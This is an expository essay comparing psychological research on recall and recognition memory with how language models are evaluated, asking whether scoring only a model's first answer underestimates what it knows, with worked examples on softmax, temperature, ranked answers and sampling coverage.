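# Recognition and Recall in People, First and Ranked Answers in Language Models: Does Scoring Only the First Answer Underestimate a Model?

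## The question and the terms it needs

Recall and recognition are two ways of testing what a person remembers. In recall the person produces the item, and in recognition the person identifies it when it is presented. People often recognise a word or fact that they could not recall a moment earlier. Researchers have found something that looks similar in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model can give a wrong answer while ranking the right one near the top by probability. Most tests score one answer per question, so they don't measure this. If the resemblance holds, those tests may make models look less capable than they are.

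Suppose a man asks his friend who wrote the play *Pygmalion*, and she cannot think of the name. When he reads out Ibsen, Wilde, Shaw and Chekhov, she picks Shaw at once. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, a psychology textbook chapter, treats this as an experience everyone has had.

The example for language models comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. "Volvo", which the researchers counted as correct, came second with 0.012, about one-sixtieth as much. An evaluator who looks only at the first answer marks the model wrong, and would do the same if "Volvo" had ranked thousandth.

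### Three tests of memory

Psychologists define recall tests by what the tester supplies. In free recall, the tester supplies only the instruction to remember. In Noba's example, people study a list of 100 words and then write down those they remember in any order. In cued recall, the tester adds a hint that does not contain the item. *Cued Recall* (Higham and Guzel, 2012) gives the related word "lion", the sentence "A ____ has stripes" and the opening letters "TI___" as hints for the word TIGER. If the question is who wrote *Pygmalion*, the hint could be "George Bernard ____".

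In recognition, the tester supplies the item. The person either judges whether it is the one they remember or picks it out from wrong items, called lures. After the 100-word list, people might circle the words they studied on a sheet that also has 100 new ones. That tests memory of an episode (whether a word appeared on the list), whereas the question about *Pygmalion* tests general knowledge, which psychologists call semantic memory. Factual tests of language models resemble the *Pygmalion* question.

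Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, provided the terms for describing the gap between these tests. An item is available if it is still in memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the present conditions. In these terms, the name Shaw was available all along but became accessible only when the friend read it out.

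### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process step by step. The model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding procedure then selects one token and appends it to the text. These steps repeat for each new token, so the model never computes a whole answer at once.

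In the worked example, a customer-service system has only four possible next tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking the customer to clarify and 0.019 for denying the request. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the system always looks up the order. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the system escalates about one time in five.

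A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the sampling is. The procedure divides every raw score z by T before it applies the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal obtain roughly these probabilities:

| T | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1.0 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
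| 2.0 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The columns stay in the same order at every temperature. "Escalating" is always second, but the chance that a sample contains it ranges from about 9% to about 25%. An evaluator can therefore change a token's chance of appearing without changing its rank.

### Ranked candidates and the single answer

Most answers take more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

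P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Sorting candidate answers by this product ranks them. An answer's rank depends on which other candidates are on the list. Nobody can list every possible answer, so Gekhman and colleagues built their list mainly by sampling from the model 1,000 times.

Greedy decoding does not always find the answer at the top of such a list. Suppose the answer to a question is a city, and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Boston" 0.4. After "New", it gives "York" 0.5, "Orleans" 0.3 and "Haven" 0.2. Greedy decoding picks "New" and then "York", but "New York" has a probability of only 0.30, lower than the 0.40 for "Boston". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes this as the main drawback of greedy decoding, which is still widely used.

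Some researchers rank single tokens instead of whole answers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while assigning a high probability to "Olympia". In two of their cases, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, replied "unsure" although the second most probable token was the right answer or a fragment of it. A token may be only the start of an answer, and Tao and colleagues accept any token that shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so they would accept "Olympic" for "Olympia".

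An evaluator or a developer can also rerank answers by generating several and choosing among them with a second score, which may come from another model. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) calls the common form best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) points out that in translation, the outcome depends both on whether the set contains a good candidate and on how accurately the second score identifies it.

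*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) observed that most evaluations of language models use one output per example, which evaluators usually obtain by greedy decoding or by sampling from the more probable tokens. Both count here as top-one evaluation, although the choice between them affects the score. Greedy decoding did better on most of the benchmarks in that study. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a polemic against scoring a single greedy output, describes the practice as "one input, one output, one bit of correctness".

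### What more samples would find

An evaluator who draws several answers can ask whether at least one of them is correct. The share of questions for which this holds is the coverage, or pass@k, where k is the number of samples. For a single question the calculation is short. If each sample is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. All k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, provided that they are independent. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains, the set of attempts fails only when every attempt in it fails, so

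coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gemma gave the right answer, "Volvo", a probability of 0.012. If we ignore other wordings of that answer, one sample has a 1.2% chance of containing it. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.988^10, or about 11%, in ten samples and about 70% in a hundred. Greedy decoding, run a hundred times under the same conditions, would give "BMW" every time.

For a whole test, the evaluator averages this quantity over questions with different values of p, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that coverage is lower than the formula predicts when attempts tend to fail together.

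### From memory to evaluation in five steps

With these terms in hand, the resemblance between the person and the model becomes an argument about how to test models:

1. When a person fails to recall an item, the item is often still in memory.
2. A model's first answer stands to its ranked candidates as recall stands to recognition.
3. A correct answer that ranks high is something that the model can do.
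4. So top-one evaluation underestimates models.
5. So evaluators should use methods that bring out lower-ranked answers.

The comparison with memory is meant to make the third step plausible. Someone who finds the comparison worthless could still accept that step on other grounds, and then accept the rest of the argument. Each step can also fail in a different way.

The claim about people is old. Koriat (2000) notes that we may later remember a name we can't recall now, or recognise it among distractors. The claim would be false if unrecalled items were usually lost and people passed the recognition test for other reasons. Guessing alone gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, and a faint memory trace might be enough to tell Shaw from Chekhov but not to produce the name. Because of this second possibility, Tulving and Pearlstone called comparisons between recognition and recall "only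 partly relevant" to whether people store enough to reproduce an item, and ran their own experiment with cues instead.

The analogy between models and people has some theoretical support. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) treats a memory trace as a probability distribution: recognition evaluates the distribution at a presented item, and recall draws a sample from it. A language model allows both operations. But the woman picked Shaw over the three lures herself, whereas Gemma ranked "Volvo" below "BMW", and researchers with the answer key picked it out of the list. If recognition requires the person or model being tested to choose the right item over the lures, ranking it second looks more like failing a recognition test than passing one, and the analogy fails. A closer counterpart might be verification, in which the model judges an answer presented to it, or the multiple-choice questions that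 Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use to test recognition in models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*

Whether a high rank reflects an ability depends on why the answer ranked high. The word "Volvo" appears in the question about the B58, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model produced it; the fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. Olympia is one of a fairly small number of well-known cities in Washington state, so a model with no information about which of them is the capital might still rank it high. The problem is worse for coverage. *When More Sampling Hurts* proves that for any answer with a probability above zero, coverage climbs towards 1 as the number of samples grows. The softmax gives every token some probability, so under plain sampling a model "can" eventually give any answer of finite length, right or wrong. Crediting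 a model with its lower-ranked answers therefore requires a cutoff somewhere between first place and anything at all. If no cutoff separates ability from luck, a high rank is no evidence of what the model can do.

Tao and colleagues say that evaluating only a model's final outputs may greatly underestimate the knowledge it stores. Whether a score is an underestimate depends on what it is meant to measure. If a test is meant to predict what a user gets from asking once, a top-one score measures exactly that and is not an underestimate, whatever answer the model ranks second. A top-one score can also be too high, because a lucky guess gets full credit. As Gekhman and colleagues remark, one correct answer does not guarantee full knowledge of the fact. Top-one scores are too low only if they are meant to measure what the model could do under better conditions, and only if the ability they miss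 exceeds the credit they give to lucky guesses.

The last step moves from a claim about scores to advice about elicitation, the evaluators' term for bringing out a model's best performance. Elicitation can involve better prompts, more samples, tools or further training. Even if top-one scores are too low, looking through lower-ranked answers might be the wrong remedy. A correct answer in second place is of little use unless something can identify it without the answer key, and every extra candidate costs money to produce and score. Other kinds of elicitation may work better. Calderon and colleagues find that letting a model reason before it answers recovers many facts that it otherwise misses. The reasoning adds text for the model to work from, which changes the probabilities of its answers, so the second-ranked answer may become the first.

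## Words that people have stored but do not recall

Someone who hears a long list of familiar words and then tries to write them down will miss some. The recall score doesn't show whether the missing words are lost or only inaccessible. To find out, an experimenter has to change only the test and keep everything before it the same. Two large groups that learn the same words in the same way have, on average, the same words in memory when the test begins. If one group then recalls more, it must have been better at retrieving them.

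### Category names as cues

Tulving and Pearlstone based their 1966 experiment on this reasoning. They tested 948 high-school students around Toronto during ordinary class periods and analysed the results of 929, leaving out 19 with incomplete answer booklets. Each class heard a tape-recorded list of words grouped under category names, such as "treason" and "theft" under "crimes". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words per category, for nine kinds of list in all.

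The students did not know the test's format beforehand. Half of each class then received a booklet of numbered blank lines, and the other half received one that listed the category names with blanks beside each. Both groups had the same amount of time.

Students given the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, although the difference on one short list was not statistically significant. The difference was largest on the list with one word from each of 48 categories, where the names added 19.8 words, or 126%. That works out to roughly 35 words with the names and 16 without.

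A category name also makes guessing easier. A student who has entirely forgotten "treason" might still write it under "crimes". To estimate the effect of guessing, Tulving and Pearlstone used published norms, which record the words that people give when they hear a category name. The average probability that a list word would come up this way was between 0.052 and 0.078, depending on the list. They then examined the list of 24 words in six categories, which had the smallest significant gain and was therefore the easiest to attribute to guessing. Students given the category names wrote down 17.7 words on average and got 15.1 right. Students without the names wrote down 14.6 and got 13.4 right. If the 3.1 extra words were all guesses, about 0.16 of a word should have been right (3.1 × 0.052), but the actual difference was 1.7 words.

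That calculation somewhat underestimates what guessing could add, because a guess under a category with four list words could match any of the four. Multiplying by four gives about 0.65 of a word, still well short of 1.7. Guessing explains the largest gain even less well. On the list with 48 categories, a student who remembered nothing and guessed once for every category would get fewer than four words right (48 × 0.078 ≈ 3.7).

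So the students with blank lines had stored about twice as many words as they wrote down, and perhaps more. Tulving and Pearlstone thought it quite possible that stronger cues would bring out further words. The 13 or so words that students missed even with the category names may have been lost or may have needed a better hint, and an experiment of this kind can't prove that a word was not stored.

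For lists with two or four words per category, the two researchers also counted the categories from which a student recalled at least one word, and the words recalled from each of those categories. The category names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have skipped, but did not increase the number of words per remembered category, which was 2.32 with or without the names. A student who had already thought of "treason" was no more likely to add "theft" because the booklet listed "crimes". This also explains why the gain was largest on lists with many categories, where students had more categories to forget.

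Cues don't always help this much. Unsworth, Spillers and Brewer (2012), in *Working memory capacity and retrieval limitations from long-term memory*, gave 60 people lists of 24 words from four categories. When the words were grouped under their category names, as in Toronto, showing the names at the test raised recall from 53% to about 69%. When the words were in mixed order without the names, people recalled 64% unaided and about 62% with the cues. Everyone did the four conditions in the same order, with the grouped and cued list last, so practice may explain part of the difference. Still, the Toronto students had heard every word together with the cue that later helped them recall it, and the 126% figure comes from those favourable conditions.

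### Ten thousand photographs

Recognition tests suggest that people store far more. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 ordinary photographs, 2,000 a day for five days, for about five seconds each. The students then saw 160 pairs, each with one photograph from the set and one new one, and wrote down which looked more familiar. They chose correctly for about 133 pairs (83%), compared with the 80 pairs expected from guessing.

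To estimate how many photographs they had retained, Standing assumed that a student who doesn't know guesses, and guesses right half the time. Each error then implies one lucky hit, so he counted the errors twice:

M = S × (T − 2E) / T = 10,000 × (160 − 2 × 27.2) / 160 = 6,600

S is the number of photographs shown, T the number of test pairs and E the average number of errors. Only five people took part, but the result fits a slightly earlier experiment. Standing, Conezio and Haber (1970), in *Perception and memory for pictures*, showed 2,560 photographs to people who then chose correctly more than 90% of the time, which implies that they retained over 2,000. People retained fewer words. Standing estimated that, out of 1,000 items, they retained 615 words, 770 ordinary photographs or 880 striking ones, such as a dog holding a pipe in its mouth.

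The figure of 6,600 counts photographs that the students could tell from unrelated ones. Standing drew the lures, the new photographs shown in the test, at random from the same large collection. A student who remembered only "a harbour with red boats" would usually choose correctly, because the lure would usually show something else. When four people picked the item they had seen from among as many as 32, Standing's estimate stayed around 90 out of 100 photographs, but those lures were random too. Harder lures would probably have lowered the figure of 6,600; Standing mentions an experiment by Goldstein and Chance in which people did poorly at recognising pictures chosen to be easy to confuse.

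Standing also compared recognition with recall. Each group of ten people studied 200 items of one kind, spent 40 minutes writing down everything they could remember, and then took a recognition test with 40 pairs. For photographs, they wrote short descriptions, such as "Train crossing a trestle". The table gives his estimates.

| Material (200 items) | Recognised | Recalled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
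| Photographs | 175 | 51.6 | 3.4 |
| Words, heard | 142.5 | 37.5 | 3.8 |
| Nonsense syllables | 48.5 | 11.25 | 4.3 |
| Words, seen | 134.5 | 24.5 | 5.5 |

Tulving and Pearlstone's caution about such comparisons applies to the ratios in the last column, which mix items that people could have produced under better conditions with items of which only a fragment was left. Someone who remembers only that one of the nonsense syllables began with Z can pick it out from a pair but can't write it down, and a better recall test wouldn't help. So the ratios can't be read as the number of stored items for each one that people can recall. Cued recall is stronger evidence of what people have stored, because the student still has to come up with the word.

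### Asking only once

A recall test can fall short for a simpler reason, which is that the experimenter usually gives it once. The psychologist Warner Brown raised the problem in the title of a paper from 1923, *To What Extent Is Memory Measured by a Single Recall?*

An experiment that Tulving published in 1967 shows how unreliable a single recall test can be. *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention* (Karpicke and Roediger, 2007) describes one group that studied a list of 36 words and then recalled it aloud three times in a row, with 36 seconds for each attempt, and went through this cycle six times. *Control Processes in Remembering* (Koriat, 2000) reports that people recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. Someone might miss a word on the first test and recall it on the second, without seeing it again in between.

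The total number of words recalled did not rise, though. Arnold and McDermott (2013), in *Free recall enhances subsequent learning*, point out that people in this group forgot words after the first of the three tests. They also recalled new ones, so the total barely changed despite a good deal of turnover. Some of this turnover may only reflect the time limit. People had only 36 seconds to say up to 36 words, whereas Karpicke and Roediger allowed two minutes in their own version to make sure that people had time to finish.

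*Spontaneous remembering after recall failure* (1974) describes an experiment with lists of 20 words in which the experimenter stopped presenting a word after the person had recalled it once. Over repeated attempts, people eventually recalled nearly all 20, and they recalled most of the words they missed on one attempt on a later one, without another presentation. Memories from ordinary life can take much longer to recall. Koriat describes a study by Williams and Hollan in which people who had graduated from high school 4 to 19 years earlier spent an hour a day trying to name their classmates. They were still recalling new names after as much as ten hours, spread over two weeks.

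In the 1970s, Matthew Erdelyi and his colleagues drew attention to cases where the total number of items recalled rises from one test to the next, because people gain more items than they lose. Psychologists call this hypermnesia. Hirsch, Kliegl and Bäuml (2026), in *Boosting hypermnesia with a cued-recall test format*, put the usual gain at two to five percentage points, or about one to three more items on a list of 60.

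The passage of time alone does not produce the gain. In an experiment reported in *Hypermnesia* (1982), 120 students studied 60 pictures and recalled them after various delays. The delay did not affect how many pictures they recalled on a first test. After the same delay, students who had already taken more tests recalled more pictures. But dividing recall into separate tests may not matter either. Roediger and Thorpe, in *The role of recall time in producing hypermnesia*, compared three short tests with one test as long as all three together. People did not recall more distinct items across the three tests than in the long one. Roediger and Thorpe concluded that repeated testing works because it gives people more time to recall, and on this account a single short test underestimates memory mainly because it ends too soon.

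Hirsch and colleagues found a much larger gain in the same direction. Their students learned 15 nouns. Half an hour later they saw the first letter of each noun, one at a time for six seconds each, and went through the full set three times. Recall rose by about 15 percentage points from the first round to the third. After a day's delay, the gain was about 10 points with these timed letters and under 3 points in free recall. The researchers suspected that students sometimes thought of a word just after its letter had vanished and kept it for the next round. When they repeated the test with all the letters on the screen at once, the gain was no longer unusually large. The time limit seems to have lowered the first score, which left more room for improvement.

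A new cue helped the Toronto students recall more words than a second try with the old cue did. After their main test, Tulving and Pearlstone gave every student a second one with the category names. Students who had the names both times recalled an average of 21.17 words on the first test and 21.20 on the second. Students who had only blank lines on the first test improved significantly on eight of the nine lists, though they never quite caught up with the other group.

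Recalling a word also strengthens the memory of it, which complicates repeated tests because the second attempt relies on a slightly different memory from the first. Karpicke and Roediger had one group of students study a list of 40 words 5 times and recall it 15 times, while another group studied it 15 times and recalled it 5 times. A week later, the first group remembered 64% of the words and the second 57%. The difference is modest, with twenty students in each group, but it goes against the idea that tests only measure what people learned by studying.

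### Real gains and looser guessing

Scores might also rise because people have become less careful. Suppose a student holds back three doubtful words on the first test and writes them down on the third. If one of them is right, her score goes up even though she remembers nothing new.

Psychologists tested this by changing how willing people were to guess. Erdelyi, Finks and Feigin-Pfau presented evidence in 1989 that such changes can affect how many items people recall correctly. Roediger, Srinivas and Waddill replied the same year, in *How Much Does Guessing Influence Recall?*, that a large change in willingness to guess had changed the amount recalled only a little, and that the effect is larger after a week than on an immediate test. Guessing therefore can't be ruled out as a contributor, and a gain of two or three points deserves more suspicion a week after study than a few minutes after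 it.

The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the material. When the words on a list are unrelated, a blind guess is almost never right, and Standing treated that chance as negligible. For photographs, he had people compare the written descriptions with 200 photographs that the writers had never seen. A description fitted one of them well about 13% of the time, so he adjusted the recall scores for such chance matches.

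Payne and Roediger, in *Hypermnesia occurs in recall but not in recognition*, gave people three tests in a row on a list of words, using free recall for some groups and recognition for others. Only free recall improved reliably. If repeated testing generally strengthened people's memory traces of the words, recognition should have improved too, unless it was already close to perfect. The result fits better with the idea that repeated attempts help people find words they have stored. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people guessed more on later recall tests, because people taking the recognition test had to choose one of four words on every question and so couldn't hold back doubtful answers.

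### Three gaps and their counterparts in models

The experiments measure three different shortfalls, and an evaluator would need a different test of a language model for each.

| Gap in people | What the tester changes | Typical result | Closest test of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall and cued recall | Adds a hint | Up to 126% more words (Tulving and Pearlstone) | Whether the model answers correctly after a hint or after reasoning |
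| Recall and recognition | Shows the item with a lure | 3.4 to 5.5 times as many items (Standing) | Verification, or multiple-choice questions |
| One attempt and several | Asks again | 2 to 5 percentage points (Hirsch and colleagues) | Coverage over many samples |

The sizes can't be compared directly because the tests require different things. Writing "Shaw" after reading "George Bernard" requires more of both a person and a model than picking "Shaw" from four names.

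Repeated recall is the loosest match of the three. The human equivalent of coverage is the number of different words that someone recalls on at least one test. That number never falls, even if the person later fails to recall some of those words and scores lower. A person's attempts also affect one another, whereas a model that answers the question afresh draws from the same probabilities each time. People leave out most answers they don't believe are right. Tulving and Pearlstone found only 73 words from outside the list's categories in the 929 booklets from their first test. A hundred samples from Gemma on the Volvo B58 would contain about one "Volvo" among many wrong answers.

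In everyday remembering, cues, repeated attempts and recognition often occur together. Koriat quotes the psychologist Raymond Nickerson's account of trying to recall the name of a street near his home. He knew it was also the name of a friend. "Elliott" came to mind and seemed wrong, but it made him think of a mutual friend called Cellier, then of Cellier's first name, Emil, and then of Emil's wife, Hilda. He recognised "Hilda" at once as the name of the street and stopped searching. Each wrong name had served as a cue for another attempt.

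None of the three gaps is between a first answer and a lower-ranked one. A student who can't recall a word usually leaves the line blank, and the experimenter has no list of the words that came close. "Volvo" was already Gemma's second-ranked answer before anyone gave the model a hint, asked it to judge the answer or drew another sample. Evidence that people store more than they recall therefore doesn't show that a model's second-ranked answer counts as knowledge.

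## Why recognition usually beats recall, and when it does not

When Nickerson searched for the name of the street, he brought names to mind and judged each one. If a neighbour had asked him "Is it Hilda?", he could have judged that name without searching. Around 1970 several psychologists used this difference to explain why recognition is easier than recall, in a theory called the generate-and-recognise account, or the two-stage account.

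### Finding a word and accepting it

Walter Kintsch published one version in 1970, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower published another in 1972. Anderson and Bower restate the steps in *A propositional theory of recognition memory* (1974). Someone trying to recall a list searches long-term memory, moving from one idea to the next. At each word, she checks whether she remembers anything that places it on the list, such as her stomach gurgling when the word appeared. If she does, she writes the word down; otherwise, she moves on. In a recognition test, the experimenter gives her the word, so she only has to make the check.

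Suppose that her search reaches a word from the list with probability G, and that she accepts a word she has reached with probability A. Then

recall = G × A

recognition = A

Since G can't be greater than 1, recall can't be higher than recognition. If G is 60% and A is 90%, she recalls 54% of the list and recognises 90%. The account also predicts that nobody should be able to recall a word they can't recognise, because any word she recalls has passed the check and should pass again when the experimenter shows it to her. Olson's dissertation on the dispute that followed, *Encoding Specificity*, describes the search and the check as two bottlenecks, where getting through both can't be easier than getting through one.

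Some things that improve recall don't improve recognition. Tversky (1973), in *Encoding Processes in Recognition and Recall*, lists several cases that Kintsch had collected. People recall common words better than rare ones but recognise rare words better. Intending to learn the words helps people recall them but makes little or no difference to recognition. Anderson and Bower found a similar split in 1972 when they put the same words on several overlapping lists. People got better at retrieving the words and worse at telling which lists they came from. These results conflict with an older view that each memory has a certain strength and that recognition needs less of it than recall does. If that were so, whatever improves recall should improve recognition too. The results can be explained if searching for a word and checking it are separate processes, because the search can then become easier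 while the check becomes harder.

### Words that people recalled but did not recognise

Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had already cast doubt on the stricter prediction. In the experiment, 16 psychology students learned 48 pairs of short words that belong together, such as TOOTH–ACHE and AIR–PORT. Students saw the left-hand word on a card, tried to say the other word, and then saw the full pair. Each student continued until they had completed all 48 pairs twice in a row without a mistake, which took about seven rounds. They then received an alphabetical list of 96 words and ticked the ones they had learned, with no time limit. Half the words were lures that also pair with the left-hand words, such as PICK with TOOTH and CRAFT with AIR.

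The students had just recalled all 48 words twice, yet they ticked only 43.4 of them on average, and the best student ticked 47. They ticked fewer than one lure each on average, so they were being careful, and they may have left blank some words they half recognised. But on the two-stage account, a student applies the same check during recall, so the same caution should have made her leave those words out then too.

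Tulving attributed this result to the different cues in the two tests, with TOOTH being a better cue for remembering the pair than ACHE. He expected that students would have recalled fewer words than they recognised if the recall test had left out the left-hand words, and would have recognised at least as many as they recalled if the recognition test had included them. The experiment tested neither of these versions, so he based both expectations on general reasoning and earlier work. He concluded that recall can't beat recognition when the cues are identical but can when they differ.

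### Cues have to match what people stored

If recognition depends on cues, psychologists need to know what makes one cue better than another. One factor may be how strongly the cue is associated with the word. People often answer "black" when they hear "white" but rarely when they hear "train", so "white" should be the better cue for BLACK. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, tested this with strong and weak cues. In published norms, the strong cues prompted the right word 42% of the time and the weak cues 1% of the time.

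In their second experiment, students studied lists of 24 words, each beside a weak cue, such as "train" beside BLACK. When tested on the first two lists, they saw the same weak cues and recalled 18.3 words on average. On a later list they were given strong cues instead, without warning, and recalled only about 5.5 words. This was not significantly different from the 7.1 words recalled by another group tested without cues. Strong cues did help students who had studied the words without cues, raising their recall from 11 words to more than 16.

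Thomson and Tulving concluded that a cue helps a person recall a word only if the person stored the word in relation to that cue. This is the encoding specificity principle, where "encoding" means forming the memory. A student who sees BLACK beside "train" may store something about soot and engines, and the cue "white" doesn't bring that memory back.

That is probably too strict. In Thomson and Tulving's first experiment, students had no earlier lists on which to get used to the weak cues, and switching to strong cues raised recall from 10.7 words to 13.9. The researchers suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues while studying. The sudden switch might also have confused students in the second experiment, so the researchers ran a third with both kinds of cue in every list, and report that it also supported the principle. But in 1975 Leo Postman found that strong new cues did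 help. The weaker claim, that a cue's usefulness depends heavily on how the person stored the word, has held up better. Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that he designed the experiments to prove Tulving wrong, and that his colleagues first disputed the result and then called it obvious.

Tulving and Thomson applied the idea to recognition in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Students again studied words beside weak cues. They then saw strong cues and wrote down whatever words came to mind, which produced about three-quarters of the words on the list. When asked to pick out the list words from their own answers, they recognized only about a quarter of them. They then saw the weak cues again and recalled more than 60% of the list. So a student could write "black", decide that it had not been on the list, and then recall it a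 few minutes later on seeing "train". She had generated the word, as the two-stage account requires, but the check failed.

### How much recall reveals about recognition

Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words. In 1975 Tulving and Wiseman looked at how often it happened in 40 conditions from 12 experiments and found a regular pattern. Hanley (1984), in *Dual processes in recognition and in recognition failure*, explains the formula they fitted to it:

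P(recognised | recalled) = P(recognised) + 0.5 × [P(recognised) − P(recognised)²]

The left side is the share of recallable words that people also recognise. On the two-stage account, it should always be 1. If recall and recognition were independent, it would equal the overall recognition rate. The formula gives a value only a little above that rate. The difference is largest, at 12.5 points, when people recognise 50% of all the words and 62.5% of the ones they can recall.

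Anderson and Bower defended a modified version of their account, which had assumed that someone who sees a word goes straight to the memory of having studied it. They now argued that a person first has to get from the printed word to one of its meanings, and may reach the wrong one. They cite an experiment by Light and Carter-Sobell in which people studied "jam" in a phrase such as "strawberry jam". People were much more likely to recognise the word later if the test phrase suggested the same meaning than if it was "traffic jam". Anderson and Bower thought that "black" also has several meanings, including the black of engine smoke and the opposite of white. A person who checks the wrong meaning finds no sign that it was on the list.

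This keeps the two stages but gives up the prediction that made the account easy to test. It could also let researchers explain any failure after the fact by supposing that a word has one more shade of meaning. A fair test needs words whose number of meanings is known beforehand. Tulving and Watkins tried words with a single dictionary meaning, such as "cactus", and found the usual failures, but even these words may have several shades of meaning, since there is more than one kind of cactus.

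In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, Muter (1978) asked 54 people to pick out the surnames of famous people, then to recall the same surnames from cues. The participants failed to recognise 53.4% of the names they later recalled. They hadn't studied a list beforehand and were relying on general knowledge, so recognition failure isn't limited to memory for word lists.

Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, compared common surnames, such as "Cooper", with ones so rare that most people know of only one bearer, such as "Kierkegaard". He gave 24 students 96 surnames, half of them lures, and asked them to circle the ones that belonged to famous people. The students then filled in the surnames after cues such as "Author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore ____".

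| | Common surnames | Rare surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised, of all famous names | 46% | 47% |
| Recognised, of the names recalled | 65% | 99% |
| The same share by Tulving and Wiseman's formula | 58% | 60% |
| The same share on the original two-stage account | 100% | 100% |

With rare names, the original prediction was almost exactly right. The only exceptions were one student who recalled Atatürk after failing to recognise the name and another who did the same with Curie. With common names, the prediction failed badly. Someone who sees "Cooper" may think of a neighbour and miss the famous person, whereas "Kierkegaard" is unlikely to bring anyone else to mind. This is good evidence for the modified account, because Muter could tell in advance which names should produce exceptions. Tulving's side could reply that the recall cues added something useful only for the common names, but,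 as Muter points out, that doesn't explain why the two kinds of name should differ.

"Shaw" is a common surname too. The friend who picked it out as the author of *Pygmalion* had the play's title and the names of three other playwrights as cues. She might have passed over it in a list of ordinary surnames.

Hanley explains word pairs differently. He argues that someone who has studied a pair as a unit recognises the right-hand word by thinking back to the left-hand one, and that this backward step can fail even if the forward step works. He relies on an experiment in which Fisher varied the direction of the association between the two words. A strong association from cue to word helped recall but not recognition, while a strong association from word to cue helped recognition but not recall. Hanley's explanation also covers some exceptions to the formula. When the left-hand item was a two-digit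 number, which is hard to combine with a word, people recognised many more of the words they could recall than the formula predicts. Instructions on how to combine the two moved the results back towards the formula.

### Familiarity and recollection

The modified two-stage account still treats recognition as one kind of check. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, argues that there are two ways to pass it. In his example, you see a man on a bus and are certain you have seen him before, but you can't say where. After wondering whether you know him from work or television, you remember that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial feeling that you have seen him before is familiarity. Mandler calls recovering who he is and where you met him retrieval, though later psychologists usually call it recollection.

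Mandler treats the two as independent. If familiarity leads someone to accept an item with probability F, and retrieval does so with probability R, then

recognition = F + R − F × R

With F at 0.5 and R at 0.4, recognition is 0.7. The subtraction keeps items that pass both ways from counting twice.

Another reason recognition usually beats recall is that, on the standard view, a feeling of familiarity is enough to accept a word but not to produce one. *Recallable but not recognizable* (Ozubko, Sirianni and colleagues, 2021) describes this view, which Andrew Yonelinas reviewed in 2002. Part of recognition's advantage therefore comes from memories that people couldn't recall however much time they had.

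Some of Mandler's evidence comes from people who sorted unrelated words into their own categories. Those who made more categories recalled more words. The number of categories was only weakly related to how well they recognised the words right after sorting, but the relationship became much stronger over the next five weeks. Mandler suggests that familiarity fades faster than the organisation people have given the words, so they come to rely more on retrieval to recognise them. He also points to people with amnesia, who seem to keep much of their sense of familiarity but do very badly at recognition when it requires retrieval. He admits that familiarity is hard to measure on its own.

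Other psychologists thought one process was enough. Benton Underwood proposed that people recognise a word by judging how often they have encountered it recently, without retrieving anything. Mandler agreed that frequency matters but objected that Underwood had not explained what counts as one encounter, since a glimpse and a long look presumably don't count equally. Tulving held that recall and recognition are the same process working from different cues, and that the whole word is a very good cue.

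Uner and Roediger (2022), in *Do Recall and Recognition Lead to Different Retrieval Experiences?*, tested that idea directly. People studied five-letter words and then saw none of the letters, the first two, three or four, or the whole word. Accuracy and reports of recollecting the word both rose steadily with the number of letters. Neither jumped at the point where cued recall became recognition, which fits Tulving's view. Reports of familiarity did not rise in the same steady way, which is harder to explain if the tests differ only in the cue. The dispute between one-process and two-process accounts remains open, but neither account requires recognition to beat recall every time.

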